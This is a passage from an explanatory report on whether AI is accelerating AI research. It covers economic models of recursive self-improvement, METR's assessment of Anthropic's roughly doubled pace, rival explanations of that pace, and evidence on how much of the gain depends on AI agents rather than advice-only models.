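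The pace can also stay constant at a higher level, but only if human input keeps growing. In this model with r = 1.2, if a company kept hiring at a steady rate, progress would eventually settle at about 1.25 times its old pace for a = 0.5 and about 1.9 times for a = 0.7.

The Cobb-Douglas form may overstate the speed-up, because it lets unlimited AI work make up for a fixed amount of human work. If every experiment needs some human time, Amdahl's law caps the rise in research input. Suppose the cap is fivefold, r is 1.2, and software used to double every six months. The next doubling takes 1.2 months. But each doubling needs 78% more research than the last, so the following three take 2.1, 3.8 and 6.8 months. By the time software has improved 16-fold, doubling takes longer than it did before the speed-up. To keep the doubling time at 1.2 months, people would have to get through 78% more work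 every 1.2 months, by hiring or by spending less time on each step.

In practice, a would probably not stay fixed. If each new model can take over more of the work, a × r can start below 1 and cross it later. Progress can speed up for a time even before that point, because handing tasks from scarce people to plentiful AI is itself a gain. That gain ends when no tasks are left to hand over. If r is only slightly above 1, a × r can exceed 1 at that stage only if people are doing very little of the thinking.

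### Whether today's feedback is strong enough

A company can find out whether its research is close to accelerating by measuring how much a better model raises research productivity, without knowing r and a separately. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) attempted this in September 2026 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They found feedback "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it appeared to be strengthening. They define such an acceleration as one in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

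Their condition multiplies three quantities, and acceleration requires a product above 1:

1. The return to research, which plays the part of r. They set it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing roughly threefold a year.
2. The proportional rise in research effort when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.
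3. The number of ECI points gained from better algorithms, about 6.5 for each unit of growth on a natural logarithmic scale (a factor of about 2.7).

The second quantity is unknown, but it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

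To see how close companies are, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and a fourfold benefit at the end, the figure Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. That is an increase of 9% per point. In the illustration above, a × r would be about 0.6.

A fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. It also covers only engineers' work, and research depends on chips too. If the true gain was twofold, the figure of 9% per point falls to about 4%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the newest models may add more per point than older ones.

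The 15% threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has recently grown tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, below their estimate for today's models. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than assumed, the return is lower and the threshold is higher. The finding is a reasonable interpretation of limited data, and better data could reverse it.

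Cunningham and colleagues also describe how acceleration could start and then stop, which they call a "growth spurt". If AI can improve only one part of training, Amdahl's law limits the overall gain. Progress also stalls when a technique is close to its natural limit: a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so early acceleration may be especially likely to stop this way.

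### Limits to adding more AI researchers

The standard model allows for duplicated work through λ, but it assumes that enough extra researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI and a co-author of Cunningham's paper, rejects that assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers join the team, the factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of finding, building and testing improvements. AI research has similar limits, because part of every training run has to wait for earlier calculations and a million AI researchers would need to avoid repeating one another's work.

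Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", meaning the tools that let many researchers work usefully at once. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is one example. What happens after full automation depends on how fast these tools improve:

| How fast the tools improve | Result, if r alone would give an explosion |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the AI workforce grows | The explosion goes ahead |
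| More slowly than the workforce, but faster than technology in general | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | A higher growth rate that need not keep rising |

An r above 1 is then necessary but no longer sufficient for an explosion on fixed inputs. Trammell still thinks automating research would probably produce one, and notes that AI systems may be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge. Nobody has measured the new parameter. Trammell suggests measuring it by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

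Keeping people in the loop probably lowers this limit. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, observes that one researcher can gain a lot from running three or four agents, but only some people get more out of 30 or 40. Few could think up 300 tasks a day. Because a non-autonomous model requires extra steps, researchers would reach their own limit sooner.

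Lambert accepts that AI is already improving AI. His term "lossy self-improvement" means that friction reduces the gain from each round of improvement. He cites the difficulty of using many agents, and points out that agents are good at improving one measure at a time, while training a leading model requires improving many together without damaging any. He also expects people to keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips. AutoML, software that searches automatically for better model designs, caused great excitement during his doctorate but never changed how he worked.

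Lambert expects progress to look "more linear than exponential", but this forecast is hard to test without knowing which scale he means. ECI scores rise by about the same number of points each time the computing behind a model, adjusted for better algorithms, grows by the same factor. A straight line on that index is therefore compatible with exponential improvement in software. His essay is an experienced practitioner's judgement and contains no estimate of how much of the gain is lost in each round of self-improvement.

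### Evidence from self-improving systems

Researchers have built many small systems that revise their own instructions, tools or training data. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey by Wen and co-authors, found that some of these systems keep useful changes and a few get better at producing the next one. But the studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement".

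Most studies of AI self-improvement could not have shown acceleration, because they did not run the right test. A better final score may only mean that the system searched for longer. To show that the method of improvement has improved, a researcher has to give its earlier and later versions the same starting system and the same budget, then compare what they produce. Showing acceleration takes a series of these comparisons in which the gain keeps growing. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 114 studies and found 26 that claimed a better method of improvement. Only four had compared methods from the same start with the same budget. In one robotics study the paper cites, the system's changes to its skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never managed the task they were for.

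The lack of a demonstrated loop is therefore weak evidence that none can exist. These studies also differ from a company's whole research programme, where feedback runs through thousands of people and large training runs, and the relevant records are mostly private.

### Replies from those who expect acceleration

Training a leading model can take months, which seems to set a minimum time for each round of self-improvement. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because companies can spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter training runs. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company could make the run three times shorter and still train with the equivalent of ten times more computing power. They also note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its computing power, so researchers may not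 always need large experiments. But GPT-4 used a familiar design, and small runs may reveal less about new designs whose benefits appear only at scale.

In a reply to Lambert's earlier Interconnects post, *State of play of AI progress*, a reader who expects a software explosion defended the largest predicted speed-ups much as Greenblatt did. The reader pointed out that these predictions assume AI does all of the research, and expected automated coding alone to make research only about three times faster.

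Another reply is that AI can also create feedback loops in hardware, by helping design better chips and eventually running the factories that make them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that the r values of the separate loops add together. Leaving aside human bottlenecks, they put the chance of acceleration at about 50% from software alone, 75% with chip design included, and 90% with chip production as well. The chip design and production loops are slower than the software loop, so progress could be accelerating and still take years to become very fast.

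*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops with the money that economic growth provides for further research. In its simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead to unlimited growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. A rule that reserves a substantial share of research decisions for people would directly prevent AI from doing so by stopping *a* from rising, but a rule that only requires a person to approve each step would not.

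## How much faster AI development became with people directing it

Cunningham and colleagues had to estimate AI's contribution to a company's research from staff surveys and public scores. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gave an outside estimate based on Anthropic's own records. People were still directing the research, but the assessment concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason.

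### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter thezvi quotes much of the assessment, they could use benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used for different kinds of training, and records of how efficient the company's training methods had become. METR also saw headcounts, code counts and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic ruled out some sensitive topics in advance and withheld a few items METR asked for.

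The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of the unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July and the last in September or October. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR relied on Anthropic's records of how these models performed and did not try them itself.

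KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic decided which evidence METR could publish.

### How the index measures progress

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty matches its capability, higher on easier benchmarks and lower on harder ones. An old model and a new one may share no useful benchmark, but the index can still compare them through models released between them, which were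 tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

AECI is Anthropic's version of this index, and METR had AECI scores for the company's internal models as well as its public ones. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that redraws METR's graph, puts the later trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. Anthropic therefore seems to have made as much progress in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years.

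METR also based its overall judgement on evidence it could not publish. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x, and some of the team disagreed with the conclusion.

### How much of the increase comes from AI

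Scores would also have risen faster if Anthropic had begun to expand its training compute faster than usual, since the earlier trend already includes growth at the usual rate. METR had the company's training compute records and says it is confident that faster growth was not the cause.

Other possible explanations are that Anthropic hired more researchers, bought more chips for experiments, or found better training methods without much help from AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, according to Brinsa, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

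METR tentatively guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. The 80% figure is subjective, and Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted assessment.

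The 80% refers to the increase in pace. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2). With the same 80% share, METR's low and high figures of 1.3x and 3x give research speed-ups of about 1.2x and 2.1x. These are slight underestimates, because AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025.

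Even 1.7x is more than some close observers had expected. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

### Assistance and autonomous work

METR's most important finding for the objection from research speed is that, according to staff, the speed-up came "primarily via AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions", although METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. If both the staff's account and the 80% estimate are right, a company can nearly double its pace while people choose the questions, judge the results and decide what goes into the next model.

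A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Amdahl's law can mislead partly because people change what they work on in this way. Even so, the law allows work to go twice as fast while people still do half of what they did before.

The finding is based on what Anthropic's employees said, and METR did not measure assisted and autonomous work separately. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a similar account in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic has little reason to understate its models' independence just before selling shares to the public, though it may have some reason to reassure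 regulators.

By 2026 Anthropic's assistants could do more than give advice. They could run code and work for long periods without a person, so the doubling does not show what strictly non-autonomous models would achieve.

### How firm the doubling is

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR accepted the redactions as a condition of access but says they leave the public relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and give competitors a roadmap.

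The public part of the case therefore depends heavily on AECI, whose results change with an assumption about task difficulty that nobody can test directly. Suppose one generation of models progresses from easy tasks to medium ones, and the next from medium to hard. Whether the second step is larger depends on how far apart the tasks are on the difficulty scale. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about this spread give results from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that METR found most of them fitted the data about equally well. The published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the error in each model's score, not the uncertainty from this assumption or from the choice of which models to include.

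A result of 1.1x would mean almost no acceleration, so AECI alone cannot establish that the pace doubled. METR's confidence in a figure near 2x must come partly from the redacted evidence.

METR says its estimate could also be too high because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the later increase was a return to normal. It says the estimate might also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in real use.

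The index may not represent all kinds of work. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Progress on "messy" tasks, where success is harder to define, might have been slower. This matters particularly for AI research, because the open-ended projects that Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at were messy in this way.

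Evidence from other companies suggests that the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. He finds that the length of task AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured in human working time, grew far more slowly on real work inside OpenAI between June and October than forecasts based on benchmarks had implied. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, so his findings don't contradict METR's. But they do make it risky to assume that a doubling on AECI means the models are twice as useful for research.

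### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had published several lower figures before METR's assessment appeared. In its August 2026 risk report, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a private version that was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) discusses what this meant for the company's risk thresholds.

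Two system cards, the technical documents that accompany a new model, estimated the acceleration that autumn. The Claude Opus 5.5 card put it at 1.5x or more, according to thezvi, and the Claude Haiku 5.5 card put it at about 1.7x. METR's own estimate was 1.9x, and it said this differed from the 1.7x figure because it had included newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

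The estimates rose as more recent models entered the data, which is consistent with progress still speeding up. But the estimates don't independently confirm one another, because they come from the same company's records and at least partly from the same index. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of the pace within weeks.

### What staff reports can add

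Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains do not add up to a gain for the company.

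Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a 4x productivity gain. Taken literally, even that claim would mean that Anthropic values its AI tools as much as it would value having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, whether coding, thinking or in meetings. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely.

People also tend to confuse finishing tasks faster with producing more value. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions, in a separate May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report.

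Code counts are a somewhat better check. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR applied several standard economic models to this increase, and all of them implied that a researcher's total output had more than doubled. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which may be too generous, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

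Cotra works backward, asking how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to double the company's pace. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so their growth rates add. If each had supplied half of the old growth and compute kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If methods had supplied two thirds, the figure would be 2.5 times. Since both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x.

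Cotra models the search for better methods with the simplest production function (ρ = 0) and gives experiment compute and labour equal weight, so the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in methods, or about 4x to 9x. She raises this to about 10x for October because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. By a 10x gain, she means each researcher does ten days' work in one day, which is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers.

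Her result is close to the 12x from the Slack polls but doesn't verify it, because she assumes that AI roughly doubled the pace. By the same arithmetic, if AI only tripled researchers' labour, methods would improve about 1.7 times as fast and the overall pace would increase by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5. Anyone who thinks the staff reports are greatly exaggerated therefore has a reason to doubt that AI alone doubled the pace.

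A strong shortage of experiment compute would increase the required gain further. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, improving methods 2.5 to 3 times as fast would take 11 to 22 times as much labour. METR saw no sign that experiment compute, training compute, data or algorithms would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months. But its view changed several times during the project as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

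Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The doubling alone does not establish that it will compound. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at a rise of about 15% in research effort for each point on the Epoch index. If staff gains doubled over four months, while AECI rose by about ten points, the increase was about 7% per point. If they doubled over two months, it was about 15%. Both figures depend on the Slack polls being accurate and on a point on AECI being equal to a point on Epoch's index, so they don't settle whether the acceleration will compound.

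### The rival explanation from reasoning training

After METR's assessment appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in a comment on the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On the ordinary Epoch index, the best available models began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived. Most of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025.

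Developers teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward method behind AlphaChip. nostalgebraist suggests that doing this on a large scale doubles a company's pace of development once, and that Anthropic got its doubling about a year after OpenAI. Hardly anyone credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speedup in 2024, because the coding agents of the time were not good enough. If AI research assistants had since caused another doubling, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up again, but nostalgebraist sees no sign of that.

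The parallel is a good reason to be cautious about the 80% estimate, but it has weak points. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the change in slope, so the explanation works only if the amount of reasoning training mattered more than its first use. It also relies on public scores, which nostalgebraist calls sparse and noisy, and which would not show a recent acceleration in OpenAI's unreleased models.

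METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule out the explanation. A company can use a growing share of its training compute for reinforcement learning while the total grows at the usual rate. If the same amount of compute raises scores more in reinforcement learning than in the initial training on text, scores will rise faster.

Both explanations could be partly right. METR thinks that causes other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025, and reasoning training could have been one of them. In that case, the disagreement is about what has kept the pace high since then. A third possibility is that Claude Mythos produced a one-time jump. dprkay fitted the scores fairly well with a jump at that point followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The later unreleased models make it less plausible that there was only a jump, with no lasting change in slope.

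Several kinds of evidence could separate the two main explanations:

| Evidence | If AI assistance is the main cause | If reasoning training is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace over the next year or two | Rises further as the assistants improve | Stays at the new level or falls back |
| OpenAI's pace, with unreleased models included | Speeds up a second time | Shows only the change in 2024 |
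| Efficiency of the initial training on text | Improves faster, because researchers there use AI too | Improves at about the old rate |
| Similar teams with and without the newest models | Teams without them make much slower progress | The difference is small |

Another year at the present pace would not settle the cause, because OpenAI's slope also stayed roughly constant after its jump. A slowdown would favour reasoning training as the explanation. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from earlier in 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of companies' computing budgets and they can no longer expand it so quickly. A second clear increase in pace, with no matching change in compute or hiring, would be hard to explain without AI assistance.

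Some of the evidence for the third test already exists. METR had historical data on efficiency in initial training and reinforcement learning, so it may have had good reason to prefer AI assistance as the explanation. Anthropic could let outsiders judge by publishing whether efficiency gains in initial training had sped up, without revealing which methods were responsible.

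## Whether advice alone would give the same speed-up

METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, where people directed the research but their AI assistants could run code and work alone for hours. Measuring how much of the speed-up would be lost without this agency would require comparing these assistants with equally capable models that can only answer questions. No AI company seems to have published such a comparison, so the evidence is indirect.

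### Anthropic's code output before and after Claude could run programs

Anthropic provides the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. It counted the lines of code each engineer merged into its shared codebase per day and described how staff were using AI at the time.

| Period | How staff used AI | Lines merged per engineer per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2023 | People wrote the code themselves | Constant |
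| 2023 to 2024 | Chatbots wrote short pieces of code, which people copied into their editors | Constant |
| 2025 | Claude began to run code | Rising |
| 2026 | Claude worked on its own for longer periods | Rising faster, to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter |

Taken at face value, this suggests that advice did not raise output and that the gain came from letting the model run code. A hypothetical task shows how that could happen. Suppose a programming job would take an engineer four hours, and a model has to run code 30 times to get it right. An agent does the runs itself and needs help twice. If each interruption takes five minutes of the engineer's time and checking the final result takes 30 minutes, the engineer spends 40 minutes on the job, a sixfold speed-up. If the model can only answer, the engineer has to handle all 30 runs, which takes two and a half hours at five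 minutes each. The final check brings the total to three hours, a speed-up of only 1.3x.

But the models also became much more capable during these years. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks in March 2024 that take a person about four minutes, and a year later Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks that take about an hour and a half. So engineers who copied code from a model in 2024 were getting weak advice. A model as capable as those of 2026 might need five runs instead of the 30 an older one needed, and the engineer in the example would then finish in 55 minutes even without an agent.

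Lines of code are also a poor measure of research. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity over quality. Good advice may even reduce the count, for instance by persuading a researcher to drop a bad idea before writing any code. The count also leaves out unmerged code, including many scripts for one-off experiments, and this omission can make a large difference. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI was writing about half of Anthropic's merged code, but probably closer to 90% of all code that was at all useful. The series is good evidence that running code helps engineers produce more of it, but much weaker evidence about the pace of research.

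### How often people still step in

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which rates its research and development work on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Mint reported that the share at level 4, where Claude "leads" and a person supervises, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at level 3, where people direct Claude closely. No measured area reached level 5, which is full autonomy.

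Anthropic's faster progress began in late 2025, when Claude led almost none of the work, so work led by Claude can't have started it. This fits the staff's account that assistance mattered most, though METR thinks causes other than AI also played a large part at that stage. But assistance at level 3 can go beyond advice. A researcher who gives Claude a new instruction every few minutes is directing it closely, even if Claude edits and tests a program in between. The index measures how much of the work Claude does and how closely people direct it, but not how often Claude runs code without asking.

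In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that over half of the successful agent tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

A November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), measured how often agents succeeded without any help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so part of the rise may not reflect better models. The rates also varied widely by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with others from the same update reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims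 AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
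| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Code for running and serving models | 25% |

Answering questions, communicating and analysing mostly involve producing text, and agents do fairly well at them. A model that can only answer prompts could do much of this work if someone gave it the data. Agents are least reliable at building and launching things, where the ability to act should help them most. Monitoring is the exception, because it requires watching a run continuously.

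Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimates how long a task can be before agents fail more than one time in five. It puts the limit at roughly 15 minutes of human work for OpenAI's research tasks between January and July 2026, with July much like the period as a whole. Even on tasks under 15 minutes, agents succeeded unaided only 86% of the time. Naam's November update, *The Real World vs the Graphs*, puts the limit at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer.

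The figures of 15 and 16 minutes don't rule out a change, because OpenAI revised its method in between and Naam adjusted the later figure. The slower-than-forecast growth he found is also compatible with OpenAI's doubled success rate on longer tasks, because an agent can become much more likely to finish a three-hour task and still fail too often to reach 80% success on any but short tasks.

An 80% success rate per task is too low for a long series of tasks. If a project consists of ten tasks that must all succeed, it succeeds about 11% of the time. If a person corrects each failure before the next task starts, it can succeed nearly always. This is probably why people still direct so much of the work at both companies. Taking agents away would therefore remove less independence than the word "agent" suggests, and mostly within each short task, where an agent may run a dozen commands before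 anybody looks.

If autonomous execution were already the main source of faster progress, one might expect OpenAI's pace to have jumped as its use of agents grew. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that agent time per researcher increased 11-fold between May and October. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI* also reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is modest, but most of the period came before the surge in agent use, and models take months to train, so a larger effect might not be visible yet.

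### Trials with programmers

Randomised trials could in principle separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed. METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025, and Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) describes it in detail. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks, most of them an hour or two long, from their own open-source projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster.

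That result is now out of date as a measure of how useful AI is. The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor called Cursor, on large projects they knew well. The result is still a useful warning about other evidence, because it shows that people can write more code while working more slowly, and that they may not notice. When the developers used AI, they added 47% more lines of code relative to the expected size of the task, though the study describes this figure as very noisy.

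METR repeated the exercise with newer tools. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, concludes that more recent models speed developers up materially, but also says the method has become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk having to work without it. The raw data therefore probably understate the gain. Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any single task hard to interpret.

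Neither trial isolates the value of letting a model act, because both compared AI with no AI. A trial that did so would need three groups using the same model: one where it can only answer, one where it works inside a fixed script, and one where it runs as a full agent. The refusals would make this difficult too, but a company could assign its own teams to the three groups for a few weeks.

### What advice has contributed so far

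The clearest examples of useful advice come from OpenAI's researchers. Those who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas for both models.

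Codex is an agent, but making a suggestion in conversation requires no autonomy. The suggestion may still depend on autonomy indirectly, if Codex had to look through code or past results before it could say anything useful. In that case, a person using a model that only answers prompts would have to find that material and paste it in.

Models also help researchers in more ordinary ways. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues with failing experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads proposed code changes and points out faults. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. The reviewer only needs to read and comment, so a rule against agents would hardly affect it.

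Anthropic has also tested advice directly, using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed a model only what had happened up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and, five months later, Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

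These were moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly. Anthropic notes that on 127 others, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. At these rates, a researcher who always followed the model's advice would do better on most decisions only if more than two thirds of their own choices were bad. But researchers can ignore advice, so the model can still be useful if they recognise when they are stuck. The test also relied on one Claude model to judge another.

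OpenAI's survey of research staff gives a rough idea of what agents add. To keep frontier coding agents for three months, staff said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. In the simple production function with equal weights (ρ = 0), losing 40% of the staff cuts the pace of research to 77% of its former level, and losing 30% of the compute cuts it to 84%. Staff therefore valued agents as if they made research about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as it would be without them.

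Unless respondents expected to keep a chat model, that range includes the value of the agents' advice, so autonomy alone should be worth no more than the range suggests. But the question was hypothetical, people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues, and a team's answers cannot capture slow effects on a whole company. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model. The newest model is both more capable and more autonomous than the 2024 model, so we can't tell which difference the researchers cared about.

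### A thousand small experiments

The time people need to carry out a model's suggestions depends on how many there are and how long each one runs. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 small experiments, and a person needs five minutes to start each one and record its result. That would take one person about 83 hours, or two working weeks. Ten people could do it in about a day, and an AI company would gladly assign them to a promising search.

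Waiting for a person to start each experiment can take longer than the experiments themselves. If each experiment takes half an hour and depends on the result of the last, an agent that never stops will finish 1,000 of them in 500 hours, or about three weeks. A person who starts each run promptly will get through about 14 in an eight-hour day and need more than 14 five-day weeks. If the experiments don't depend on one another, the person can start dozens at a time, and most of this delay disappears.

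A simple script, like the fixed loop around the model in AlphaEvolve, removes both delays. A competent programmer could write one in an afternoon, and so could the model. This kind of research would stay almost as fast as it is with agents under a rule that allowed such scripts, but requiring a person to start every run could slow it nearly fivefold in the example.

The script works only because somebody knows in advance what must happen after each suggestion. Other work is less predictable. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the machines. Claude examined the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days. A script could have tested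 a list of settings, but only after someone had worked out that they were worth testing. A rule against agents would forbid letting the model decide what to look at next without approval.

### A few large experiments

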